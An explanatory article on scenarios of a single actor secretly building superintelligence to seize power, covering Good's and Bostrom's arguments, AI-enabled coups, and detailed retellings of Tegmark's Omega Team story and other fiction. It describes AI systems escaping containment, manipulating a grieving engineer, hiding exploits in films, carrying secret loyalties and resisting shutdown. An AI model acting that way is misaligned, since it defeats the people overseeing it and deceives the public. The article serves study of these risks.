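# Scenarios of a single actor secretly building superintelligence to seize power

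## The scenario and the ideas behind it

Writers and researchers have described scenarios in which an actor (a company, a state, a small group or a single person) builds an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, hides it, and uses it to take control of a country or the world. Some actors hide the AI's existence. Others run a well-known company and hide only how capable its best system has become, or whom that system really obeys.

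The best-known version is a fictional story in *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in which a company team called the Omegas secretly takes over the world. Since 2025, researchers have written other versions as forecasts, with company leaders and heads of government as the actors. The older ideas behind the plot are a 1965 argument about self-improving machines and two terms that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined for what a large enough lead in technology would bring.

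### Superintelligence, compute and alignment

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He suggests judging intelligence for this purpose by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood or felt anything.

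Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. An actor with more compute can run more copies of a model at once, so one superintelligence may amount to a very large workforce. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *Extreme power concentration* that many people believe the leading projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade.

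The need for compute also narrows the list of possible actors. The most capable models now require large data centres. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* said in 2014 that AI research requires only a personal computer, which would make a hidden project easy to house, but this no longer holds for those models. According to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in the first quarter of 2026. Anyone trying to build superintelligence secretly today most likely already owns large data centres, can commandeer them, or has to rent them from somebody who might ask what they are for.

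Alignment is the work of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers instil those aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like during training, and sometimes the model learns the wrong ones. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the example that people who grade a superhuman system may end up rewarding it for tricking them into overrating its work. The intended aims need not be good, so an AI that faithfully carries out a would-be dictator's plan counts as aligned.

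### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The usual argument for expecting one project to pull far ahead of the rest goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he did not write the paper as a warning about tyrants. His argument, with one step that Chalmers makes explicit, runs as follows.

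1. Suppose there is a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first machine, so a machine better than anything people can design is also better than the first one.
5. Its successor is in the same position, and so is the successor's successor. Intelligence runs away from the human level in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

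Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is, as Tegmark quotes him, "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations omit this condition, but an actor who wants to rule by means of the machine depends on it. Tegmark's Omegas choose their strategy because they accept Good's argument.

Chalmers recast the argument as three premises: AI will reach the human level, it will then be extended beyond that level, and the result will be amplified into superintelligence. Anyone who doubts the conclusion then has to say which premise fails. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", his word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a loss of interest, or people who set out to prevent it. Secrecy is a defence against the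 last of these. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems, which Chalmers acknowledges somebody might deny.

His time limits are loose. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, which would be far too slow for a secret seizure of power. The scenario needs speed as well, and Bostrom offers a simple way to think about speed:

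dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimisation power" (roughly, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) and R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the project's own staff, from the rest of the world and, increasingly, from the system itself. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than the other two sources combined.

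If the AI does all the work after the crossover, O equals I, and if R also stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. In a second example, R falls as the system improves. A system that had been doubling in capability every 18 months then needs only 7.5 months for its next doubling after the crossover, and it is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers these only as illustrations. One could just as easily assume that R rises in step with I, in which case the two cancel and progress continues at a steady pace, without an explosion. He concedes that nobody knows much about how R behaves near the human level, and that a slow transition cannot be ruled out.

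Before the crossover, a secret project depends on its employees and on whatever it can take from research elsewhere. After it, the AI does most of the work, so the actor could in principle let people go, or shut them out, without slowing the project much.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's definition, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The lead in time need not be long. Bostrom imagines two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader gets there, the follower is still three months short of its crossover. The gap in ability is then enormous, and the leader can use it to disable the follower. This result depends entirely on the sharp acceleration at the end, because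 with even progress a six-month lead would remain an ordinary commercial one.

The winner might then set up a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The term covers not only a world dictatorship but also a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligence that kept the peace and otherwise stayed out of sight. Bostrom sees real advantages in a good singleton, because it could end arms races. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because there would be no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or serve as a model for reform. It might also last for ever if its surveillance were good enough.

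An actor with the advantage might not use it. Bostrom gives the example of the United States, which alone had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. It may have been able to impose a world order by force, but it did not. Its reasons to hold back included moral objections, the suffering it would cause, and uncertainty about the outcome. Bostrom expects a larger technological lead to weaken such restraints, because a state that could disarm every rival at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted to do so.

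Both terms concern the whole world, but many of the scenarios involve only one country. These scenarios are called AI-enabled coups. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power over a country, with AI doing work that once needed many human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for Forethought, argues that such a coup could lead to control of the world, because someone seeking that control might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI.

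### Human takeover and AI takeover

Most public worry about superintelligence is about machines that turn against everyone, including their builders. In presenting their report, Davidson and colleagues compared that danger with the danger of a single actor using superintelligence to seize power, outlining each in three steps.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
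| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

In an AI takeover, an AI system pursues its own goals against the wishes of the people who built it, while in a human takeover, whether of one country or of the world, it obeys a person or a small group. The system may do much the same things in either case, such as breaking into computer networks, designing weapons and outwitting officials.

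A human takeover therefore assumes that alignment has succeeded, at least towards the actor. The AI has to keep pursuing the actor's aims when it is much cleverer than the actor, when no human can check most of its work, and when it has enough power to stop obeying. If it stops pursuing those aims, the human takeover becomes an AI takeover. Conspirators are badly placed to prevent this. An honest developer can have hundreds of people look for signs of disobedience, but someone planning an illegal seizure of power can hardly show the plan to staff who would oppose it, and so has to trust the AI more. Forethought notes that an AI takeover, by contrast, would suggest that alignment had failed completely, though the developers might have given the AI decent values and failed only to make it averse to seizing power.

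Some cases fall in between. An AI might leave a human ruler in office for years because a human figurehead is useful in dealing with foreign governments, while the ruler still believes the orders are his or her own.

It is also unclear whether people should fear a human takeover or an AI takeover more. In a note it labels as rough, Forethought leans towards fearing the human one more. It argues that present-day models are on the whole more patient and honest than people, and that a person willing to take over the world is likely to be more ruthless than most, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. But it adds that future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward little besides success, and that an AI with the resulting drives might spend the future on things of almost no value to humans. The comparison is between two extremes, the kind of human who would seize power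 and the kind of AI that would, and no one has experience of either on this scale.

### Trust, concealment and political control

In every version of the scenario, the actor must work out whom it has to trust, what it has to conceal, and how to gain political control.

The need for members to trust one another has long been a weakness of conspiracies. Bostrom gives the example of a hundred people in a position to seize power. Sixty of them can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the other twenty-five, and then twenty of the thirty-five can shut out the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to stick to the existing rules. A system made of perfectly loyal AI parts would not split in this way, and it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. But the actor would still have to trust the AI and, until the AI can do everything, some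 engineers, guards and suppliers too.

The scenarios differ in what the actor must conceal. Bostrom imagines a project that looks like ordinary software development and that only a skilled reading of its code would expose. A famous company cannot hide that it builds AI, but it can keep its strongest model for itself and play down what that model does. In other scenarios, the model is in use everywhere but has a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone it should. Different people might discover each of these secrets. A chip supplier may notice an unexplained data centre but would learn nothing about a secret loyalty, which outside testers would have to look for.

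The actor must also turn superintelligence into power over people, which is the step that authors most easily skip. 80,000 Hours describes three routes, which may reinforce one another. The actor can seize existing institutions, for instance through control of military AI. It can grow so rich that it sways governments or no longer needs them. Or it can weaken people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together. The last two lead to political capture, in which governments formally remain in place while somebody else controls them through money, media, elections or officials. Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme only once it is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it, so winning one election or surrounding one palace is not enough.

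### What each kind of evidence can show

A scenario can show that an actor with certain means could get from the first step to the last without a contradiction, but not how likely that is. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. That is the probability of one particular scenario, however, and many others may lead to the same outcome. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the limits of its own invented scenario, which it calls "very stylised".

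A formal argument such as Good's makes its assumptions explicit, so that, as Chalmers puts it, opponents can see what they need to deny and what denying it would commit them to. Other evidence is needed to judge whether the assumptions are true. To assess likelihood, Stead and Hobbs propose looking at historical cases, current trends and the probable effects of AI.

Experiments can show that a particular system did a particular thing, such as changing people's minds or hiding a loyalty from its testers. They are much weaker evidence of what a stronger system would do outside the laboratory, and no evidence of whether anybody will try to seize power. The record of companies and governments shows how people with power over AI behave when the stakes are real, but it leaves out whatever stayed secret. Only forecasts estimate the probability of the whole scenario, and these are judgements with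 no track record to check them against, because such an event has never happened.

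## The Omega Team: a company takes over the world in secret

Tegmark opens his book with the story of the Omega Team. Nautilus published most of it as an excerpt, *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). For simplicity, he set the story in the economy of his own day, although most researchers then thought human-level AI was at least decades away. He expected such a plan to become easier as people did more business online with no questions asked. In chapter 4 he returns to the plot, points out its weaknesses and gives it much worse endings.

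### The first weekend

The Omegas are a research team inside a company that makes its money from ordinary AI products. Their colleagues fondly regard them as dreamers who are always decades from success, a view the Omegas encourage to hide that they are very close. The chief executive chose each of them for talent, ambition and idealism, and has warned them that governments might kidnap them to stop the project or get its code. They go ahead anyway because, like many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, they believe that if they hold back, somebody with worse motives will get there first.

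Their AI, Prometheus, is still worse than people at many things, including social skills. The Omegas have focused on making it good at programming AI systems because, by Good's argument, a machine that can improve itself will soon be able to learn everything else. Prometheus runs on purpose-built computers in a locked room with no internet connection, but it has a stored copy of much of the web to learn from.

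The team starts Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, while their families think they are on a company retreat. Prometheus begins as a slightly worse programmer than its makers, but it works so fast that it does thousands of person-years of work in minutes. It finishes its first redesign of itself within an hour. The fifth version, at two in the afternoon, far exceeds the team's targets, and by nightfall the tenth is ready to earn money.

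The Omegas start on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people earn small payments for jobs such as transcribing recordings or sorting pictures. Buyers see only the finished work, so a program that does it well can pass for a person. Over the preceding months, the Omegas have opened thousands of accounts under invented names. Prometheus can do about half the types of job on offer, and for each type it writes a small program that does only that job. The Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud service and take in more than two dollars for every dollar of rent.

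Buyers usually pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the money on renting more computers. Their funds double every eight hours, which multiplies them by eight each day. This is growth of about 9% an hour (the eighth root of 2 is about 1.09), which Tegmark compares with the 9% a year that might please an ordinary investor.

He does not say how much they start with, but it can be roughly estimated from the growth rate. By Sunday the Omegas are making about $1 million a day. Their money doubles six times between Friday evening and Sunday evening, a 64-fold increase, so a stake of $10,000 to $20,000 would have been enough, and they would not have needed to ask the company's finance chief for it. At the same pace, ten more doublings would turn $1 million into $1 billion in a little over three days. But the Omegas stop at $1 million a day because the marketplace is running short of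 jobs and they find that earning more would attract attention.

### Why the Omegas make films

Computer games look like the obvious next business. Prometheus could make a highly addictive game in a day, using $1 million of rented computing, and the Omegas think it might bring in $250 million in a week. (A real game, *Skyrim*, took more than $400 million in its first week in 2011.) Growing $1 million into $250 million takes about eight doublings. With one day to make the game and seven to sell it, the money would double about once a day, or grow about 3% an hour. That is slower than on MTurk, but the market is vastly bigger. With several new games a day, the Omegas would expect to earn $10 billion before long.

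The team's security specialist talks them out of it. None of them knows how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they have decided to keep it confined. The main system can only send messages and documents to one computer that they control. The MTurk programs run in the cloud, each inside a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer. The virtual machine, nicknamed Pandora's Box, simulates a computer with no keyboard, screen or network. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The box then erases its memory and reinstalls the program from scratch, so the program cannot learn from one job to the next.

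A modern game would not work in such a box, because it needs full use of the player's machine. A technically minded player might also take the code apart, find the box and wonder what was in it. The same objections apply to almost any other software the Omegas might sell, in a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Omegas choose to make films because they want a product that is valuable, purely digital and easy for a human to check. By Sunday morning, Prometheus can watch a two-hour film and read its reviews in about a minute. After a few hundred films, it predicts quite well how audiences will react. The Omegas spend most of the day's MTurk profit on its first production, an animated fantasy comedy, and some of them cry at the end when they watch it that night.

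Their streaming site opens the following Friday with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of each series is free, and the others cost 49 cents. New series follow in all the main languages and for all ages from toddlers up. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months, making the company one of the world's largest media businesses. If all of that came from 49-cent episodes, people would be buying about 200 million a day.

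| Business | Figures in the story | Time to double | Growth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk piecework | More than $2 back for each $1, after about eight hours | 8 hours | 9% |
| Computer games (rejected) | $1 million becomes $250 million in eight days | 1 day | 3% |
| Films and series | $10 million a day after one month, $100 million after three | About 18 days | 0.16% |

The comparison is rough, because the first two rows show invested money and the last shows daily revenue, but growth still takes more than fifty times as long as it did on the first weekend. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since even a brilliant series takes time to attract viewers. Much of the rest comes from the Omegas' own caution.

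The Omegas limit piecework because they fear discovery. They also keep to animation, even though Prometheus could soon produce simulated actors that viewers would take for real people, because somebody would ask who the actors were. In a passage of the book that the excerpt omits, they consider having Prometheus hack into companies for inside information and then betting on the companies' shares, but decide that the profit is not worth the attention.

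The Omegas give up more because they fear that Prometheus will escape. They rule out games and other software, and later robot factories that it could control directly. When Prometheus works out how to make far better computer hardware, they hire human scientists and engineers to build it, which takes up to two years. An actor who trusted the AI completely, or who did not mind being noticed, could have moved much faster.

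### Shell companies and hidden ownership

The film business has no visible connection with the Omegas. Its cover story is that it buys most of its programmes from independent producers in poor parts of the world. The Omegas claim that these invented suppliers are in cities such as Tiruchchirappalli in southern India and Yakutsk in Siberia, which few journalists will visit. The only people they employ there work in marketing and administration. Anyone who asks is told that the production team works somewhere else and is not giving interviews at the moment.

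As the company succeeds, people begin to speculate that it has a very powerful AI. The Omegas respond with disinformation. Spokespeople in a new Manhattan office repeat the cover story. The company also hires real screenwriters around the world, partly as decoys, none of whom has heard of Prometheus.

Renting ever more computing power would also look odd, so shell companies with no apparent link to each other build large data centres. Prometheus designs them, using only hardware that anyone can buy. The sites run largely on solar power, and neighbours are told they are "green data centers". The staff believe they are running a commercial cloud service whose sales office is elsewhere.

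The scientists and engineers who develop the new hardware work at several sites. They receive research reports that supposedly come from colleagues at the other sites, but Prometheus writes them all. Prometheus already knows the next steps, so progress depends mainly on how quickly people can learn. It therefore starts them on tools that they can master quickly and then use to build better ones. Within two years the teams are making the best computers in the world, which the Omegas use only to upgrade Prometheus.

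Other inventions do go on sale, under many names. A South Korean start-up offers a battery that stores twice the energy of a laptop battery at half the mass. A Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as its best rival, and a German one makes wire that superconducts at room temperature. The public sees a golden age of independent start-ups, but the Omegas own all of these companies through chains of intermediaries that lawyers set up.

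These companies, and the robots that some of them make, put a great many people out of work. The companies spend a large part of their profits on hiring these people for community projects, such as schools, health care, care for the elderly and cheap housing. Prometheus works out which jobs will do the most good in each place for the least money. Local politicians receive generous donations and some of the credit. Nearly everyone agrees that the projects are long overdue.

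### News, elections and the Alliance

Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add free news channels that carry no advertisements and are meant to lose money. The channels attract the best reporters with high salaries and pay members of the public for tips. Many of the scoops they credit to ordinary citizens actually come from Prometheus, which finds them by watching the internet.

In politically divided countries, the Omegas give each faction its own channel, and the channels appear to have different owners. Sometimes they buy a channel the faction already trusts, remove the advertisements and slowly introduce their own material. Where a government censors the news, they comply at first. Prometheus tells them which politicians to flatter, which they can safely expose and whom to bribe. Rival broadcasters cannot compete with a better, free product, and many sell to buyers that later turn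 out to be owned by the Omegas.

The Omegas wait about two years before they use these channels for persuasion in earnest. By then the channels are the most trusted news sources in the world. The Omegas change the content gently. Stories about money and power replace personal attacks and rumours, coverage of old enemies becomes kinder, and documentaries describe what a nuclear war would do to each country.

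Tegmark describes one technique in more detail, the "persuasion sequence". Each video in the series shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes the viewer want to watch another that will shift it further. To calm a conflict between two countries, the Omegas release fair-minded histories of it in both. News reports explain who profits from prolonging the conflict, while entertainment channels introduce likeable characters from the other side. The Omegas also offer online courses, many of them free, that Prometheus tailors to each learner's knowledge and background. Prometheus can use the same skill at holding students' interest to keep voters watching the Omegas' videos. Tegmark assumes that these methods work, which would need to be tested by experiment.

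The public comes to support seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, smaller social services, smaller armies, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Each has honest supporters, but together they weaken everyone who might resist the Omegas. Lower taxes, fewer services, smaller armies and open markets reduce the power of states, and socially responsible companies, most of them owned by the Omegas, step in where governments have withdrawn. Democracy helps the Omegas because voters who watch their channels are easier to influence than an established ruler. Traditional business leaders lose out in the free market to firms backed by Prometheus, and political parties and religious groups can't persuade people as well as Prometheus can.

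Those who lose out fail to organise. Conservatives hear their opponents using conservative slogans. The left dislikes the cuts in services but is delighted to see less poverty and smaller armies, and it can hardly deny that the services have improved. Old industries compete with each other for the same government bailouts. Most voters say that life is getting better. Buying their goodwill is cheap because the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus, so doubling their income would cost only about another 4% of that total.

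Parties that adopt the seven slogans win landslides in one country after another. Hardly anyone knows that Prometheus has picked the most promising people to groom as candidates and does everything it can to get them elected.

A group of companies then founds the Humanitarian Alliance, officially to coordinate their community projects. It gives people work in its cause rather than just money, and many become more loyal to it than to their own governments. Its budget grows far larger than those of all governments combined. States still exist but have little left to do. Some dictators and others refuse bribes and resist by force, and carefully planned coups and uprisings remove them.

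This is political capture on a world scale, and it depends on the order of the steps. The Omegas use money from films to fund research, and money from research to fund community projects and free news. These earn them the public trust and gratitude that later win elections. By the time the Omegas show any sign of a political programme, they already own much of the economy and most of the news. They use force only at the end, against a few rulers whose removal most of the world probably welcomes.

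### Who trusts whom

The Omegas have no means of checking their chief executive, and nothing in the story suggests that they could remove him. He chose people who would believe in him, and they know only what he has told them about his long-term aims. They also believe that someone worse will win if they don't, which makes any delay look dangerous and so discourages awkward questions.

The Omegas are far more suspicious of Prometheus, but mainly of its code. They refuse to run its games on ordinary computers, yet they follow its business plan from the first week. They let it design the data centres that house it, choose candidates for office and recommend bribes. Running its code in a virtual machine does not protect them from bad advice. If Prometheus were steering them towards a goal of its own, each step could still look like a success. It also produces far more documents than they have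 time to examine.

The employees have never heard of the Omegas, so they do not need to trust them. Each person knows one small and believable part of the business and assumes that others elsewhere are doing the rest. This is one of the story's more convincing features, since large firms with many subcontractors often look like this to the people who work in them. It also allows the workforce to grow enormously without anyone else understanding the plan.

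The scenario requires that the people involved never share what they know with each other. An engineer who phoned the supposed author of a report at another site might have exposed the whole arrangement. The lawyers must know that the companies belong together, even if they don't know why, and the officials who take bribes know that somebody is paying them, yet none of them talks for years. The parent company, its owners and its finance chief do not appear in the story after the first weekend.

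The Omegas deceive the public with reporting that is mostly true. In censored countries, their private motto is to tell the truth but "maybe not the whole truth". Fact-checking would find few errors, because the deception lies in who owns the channels, what they cover and why. Viewers who compare two opposing channels can still be deceived, because the Omegas may own both.

### The pleasant takeover and its missing purpose

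By the end, wars have largely stopped, and health and education have improved almost everywhere. Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) drily calls the result "a bureaucrat's idea of a vastly better place". These improvements help the takeover, since people whose lives are getting better seldom revolt. But the old elites lose money and influence, and ordinary savers suffer too. Most of the Omegas' companies are not on the stock market, and the listed companies competing with them earn less and less, so share prices keep falling and pension funds are threatened.

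The pleasantness also makes the Omegas harder to condemn than a conqueror who starves people. Because they feed people, a reader who still objects has to object to secret rule itself, however kind its effects. Tegmark asks whether readers would want such a plan to succeed or would want to prevent it, and recommends the question for after-dinner conversation. The book's epilogue may explain some of the cheerfulness. In it, he complains that books and films about the future are mostly gloomy, and argues that people need attractive visions to work together.

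He does not approve of the plan, at least by the standards he supports elsewhere in the book. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which he helped run, drew up the Asilomar principles with AI researchers and others at a conference. At least 90% of attendees agreed with each principle. One holds that control of highly advanced AI should respect and improve civic processes rather than subvert them. Another holds that superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and benefit all of humanity rather than a single state or organisation. The Omegas corrupt elections in much of the world, though they might claim to benefit everyone.

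The prelude ends with the question of what the Omegas want the power for, and in chapter 4 Tegmark admits, "I honestly don't know". Almost nothing in the first part of the plan depends on the answer. A benevolent group and a tyrannical one would both need the money, the shell companies and the trusted news, so an observer who discovered the scheme halfway through could not tell from its good works which of the two was behind it.

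Chapter 5 offers several continuations. If the Omegas keep Prometheus confined for good, the result could be anything from a world without disease, poverty or crime to one in which the rulers demand worship and use other people for entertainment. Even if the rulers start out decent, their goals may change into something terrible over a few generations, and Tegmark points out that no one has yet designed a government that reliably lasts for thousands of years. As long as the Omegas fear that Prometheus will escape, they can safely use only inventions that they understand, which limits what they can build.

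Alternatively, the Omegas might find a way to make Prometheus want people to flourish, and then hand control to it. Prometheus could rule openly as a benevolent dictator, with strict laws and constant surveillance that most people accept. Or it could go into hiding, erase everyone's knowledge of it and help only in ways that look like luck. People would then believe again that they were running their own affairs.

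### The darker versions in chapter 4

Tegmark considers these scenarios among the fastest and most dramatic possibilities, but he does not present them as the most likely. He thinks they deserve study because nobody can show that they are extremely unlikely, and people can take precautions only against dangers they understand.

In the totalitarian version, the chief executive has secretly had goals like Hitler's or Stalin's all along, or power corrupts him. Intelligence agencies can already record huge numbers of messages and calls. Prometheus could also interpret them and combine them with camera footage, card payments and phone locations. The ruler could then require everyone to wear a "security bracelet", on the pretext of fighting crime and helping in medical emergencies. It would report the wearer's position, health and conversations. It could punish minor offences with electric shocks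 or drugs that cause pain or paralysis, and would inject a lethal poison if the wearer tried to take it off.

Such a ruler would hardly need a police force. Tyrants have always faced the risk that human officers would refuse an order to kill every member of some group, and the bracelets would remove that risk. Tegmark thinks people would find it virtually impossible to overthrow such a state.

A regime of this kind could begin where the benign version of the story ends. A leader who did not care about winning elections could also skip the films, the news and the community projects, and have Prometheus design weapons that nobody else understood. For example, a slow-acting disease could infect most people before anyone noticed, and the ruler could then announce that only the bracelet can deliver the cure. The original Omegas are patient by choice, because they want public approval.

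The chief executive's intentions may not matter, because in another variation armed federal agents storm the headquarters, arrest the Omegas as a threat to national security and take Prometheus for the government. The agents may actually work for a foreign power or a competitor. The plot depends on years of secrecy, but Tegmark concedes that hiding such a large project from state surveillance would be hard even in 2017, and that progress in AI may make it harder still.

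In the longest reworking of the story, Prometheus escapes and the human takeover becomes an AI takeover. This requires neither malice nor resentment. If the Omegas have given Prometheus the goal of helping humanity flourish as quickly as possible, it has a reason to escape because they are slowing it down. They double their money every eight hours during the first weekend, but take many years to complete the rest of the takeover.

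Tegmark compares the AI's position to that of an adult in a world where a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five. Some small children have locked the adult in a cell and want help. They will not let the adult out to show them how to plant food, they cannot read instructions, and they refuse to bring tools into the cell. An adult who loved these children would still try to escape, for their sake. The Omegas also cannot rely on having set the AI's goal. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because it leads to children, but people who know this still use contraception.

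In the main escape scene, Prometheus manipulates Steve, a junior member of the team whose wife has recently died in a road accident. It can tell the Omegas apart by the rhythm of their typing, and it identifies Steve by comparing his spelling mistakes with his online writing. One night, when he is alone at the terminal, Prometheus shows him a simulation of his wife, built from videos, social media posts and her published stories. The simulation persuades him to switch on the camera, which breaks the rules, and Prometheus improves the imitation by watching his face.

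She also begs him to bring her old laptop, so that she can recover her memories, and the next night he connects it to the terminal. Steve sees little danger because the laptop is offline and the building blocks all radio signals. But the laptop has had no security updates since her death, and Prometheus breaks into it within seconds and hides software on it. Steve takes it home and turns off his wireless network before he opens it. The hidden software gets into a neighbour's network instead, and from there into computers around the world. Those computers attack the Omegas' control computer from outside, where its defences are weak, so that Prometheus can copy itself out.

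The Omegas could have required two people at the terminal and allowed only typed text. Tegmark suggests that a whole group might still give in, since Prometheus can offer people so much that they want. He also describes how Prometheus could escape through the films, a business the Omegas chose because they thought films were safe. A film file can contain data that a faulty video player runs as instructions. Prometheus could hide such data among thousands of hours of material and wait for a viewer with an old computer. It could also hide a puzzle in the dialogue, with a cash prize for anyone who follows the clues and runs the program they lead to.

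Once free, Prometheus starts without money, a supercomputer or human helpers. It first stores itself on hacked computers and earns its first $1 million on MTurk in about a day. Then it opens the games business that the Omegas were afraid of, which brings in $250 million in the first week. The games secretly use a fifth of each player's computing power. Like the Omegas, Prometheus hires people to be the public face of its companies, but they do not realise that nearly everyone they meet in interviews and board meetings is a simulation. Later it builds robots freely, some of them in secret factories in old uranium mines. It has no jailers to satisfy, so it gains control much faster than the Omegas did.

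Tegmark acknowledges that all these versions assume that the AI goes from below human level to far above it within days and that a single power ends up in control. He reports that well-known researchers disagree about both assumptions. The reviewer Impett objects in *Prometheus Wired* that Tegmark disregards the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence.

The speed of Prometheus's improvement depends on what Bostrom calls a hardware overhang. The Omegas have made up for poor software with an enormous number of computers, so Prometheus can improve many times over just by rewriting its code, which takes minutes or hours. If each improvement had needed new chips, it would have taken months or years. The explosion can begin only when the AI does the work of improving itself for much less than a programmer's wage. An AI that did one person's work for $1 million an hour would make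 headlines, but its owners would go on paying human programmers to improve it.

The Omegas double their money every eight hours only because nobody else can do what Prometheus does. If other companies had similar software, they would offer to do the same MTurk jobs, and the price would fall to almost nothing. The same would happen with films and everything else the Omegas sell. A transition that took decades would give rivals plenty of time to catch up.

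## Secret machines of control in other fiction

Novelists and screenwriters invented secret machines of control long before Tegmark wrote about the Omegas. In five works from 1966 to 2025, the builders are a government, an intelligence chief, a private spy firm, the head of a data company and a group of billionaires. Only some of them keep control of what they build, and nearly all think they are saving the world.

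### Governments and their spies

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the government of the United States of North America secretly builds a computer inside the Rocky Mountains to control the country's nuclear weapons. The computer expert Charles Forbin leads the project. The President wants the machine and is eager to hand it the burden of deciding, so nobody has to win over any officials. The government keeps the project secret from the Soviet Union until Colossus is running, then reveals it, because a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it.

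Colossus then detects that the Soviets have secretly built a similar computer, Guardian. The two machines demand a link and soon understand each other better than their makers understand them. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. The governments then keep secret that they are no longer in charge. In the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, technicians try to disable the warheads during routine servicing, but Colossus notices and blows up missiles in their silos. It then announces its rule to the world. Its builders cannot stop it because they made it impossible to reach or switch off, to protect it from enemy sabotage.

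The film cost $2 million and earned about $309,000 at the box office. Jones wrote two sequels, in which people need help from Mars to disable Colossus and then learn that the Martians want half of the Earth's oxygen.

*Rainbows End* (2006) is a novel by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which machines surpass people and the future becomes hard to predict. In the novel, Alfred Vaz, a senior Indian intelligence official, is developing a way to plant beliefs in people's minds, known as "you gotta believe me". European and Japanese intelligence officers notice a trial of it, in which a virus makes people susceptible and an image then makes them crave a particular sweet. Vaz cannot stop their investigation, so he joins and steers it.

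Vaz hides the research among the biology laboratories of San Diego. To satisfy his colleagues, he arranges a break-in that is supposed to find nothing, and hires an anonymous hacker called Rabbit, who may be an AI, to organise it. Rabbit works out what Vaz is hiding, a girl follows her grandfather into the laboratories, and the operation fails. Weapons that can kill millions are becoming cheap enough for anybody to use, and Vaz sees no way to stop people using them except by controlling what they want. The novel won the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes for science fiction, in 2007.

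### How a private firm gets a government's surveillance data

The American crime series *Person of Interest* (CBS, 2011–2016) gives the fullest account of how an actor might get round a government. Its hero, the reclusive billionaire Harold Finch, built an AI called the Machine for the United States government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Machine monitors the country's communications and camera footage to predict murders and terrorist attacks. The government keeps it secret from the public, while Finch hides from the government that the Machine also sends him the social security numbers of people in danger from ordinary crimes, whom he and a few helpers try to identify and save.

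Finch distrusts both the government and his own creation. Flashbacks show that early versions of the Machine hid code from him, started a fire to suffocate him and broke into a colleague's computer. He therefore made it erase much of its data every night, much as the Omegas' virtual machines do after each job. He also built it as a closed system, so officials, like Finch, receive only a person's number and cannot choose the Machine's targets. This guards against tyranny but makes a more obedient system attractive to the officials.

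John Greer, a former British intelligence officer who runs the private intelligence firm Decima Technologies, offers such a system, called Samaritan. He gets it running during the third season.

1. He steals the software. Samaritan began as a project of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, and Congress cancelled it when Finch finished first. Its designer kept a copy in a bank vault. A Decima agent posing as the bank manager swaps the drives for replicas, and Greer then shoots her.
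2. He obtains the hardware. Decima takes an advanced chip from an NSA laboratory. The head of an energy company diverts generators meant for Iraq to power Samaritan, and Greer has him killed too.
3. He benefits when the government loses its existing system. Vigilance, a violent group that campaigns for privacy, publishes secret documents about the Machine. Senator Ross Garrison, who oversees the programme, denies that it exists and orders it shut down.
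4. He buys a congressman, who agrees to help with legislation giving Decima access to the surveillance feeds. The price is inside information about shares.
5. He offers Garrison a free trial. Samaritan gets the data for New York for 24 hours, and Greer uses them to hunt for Finch.
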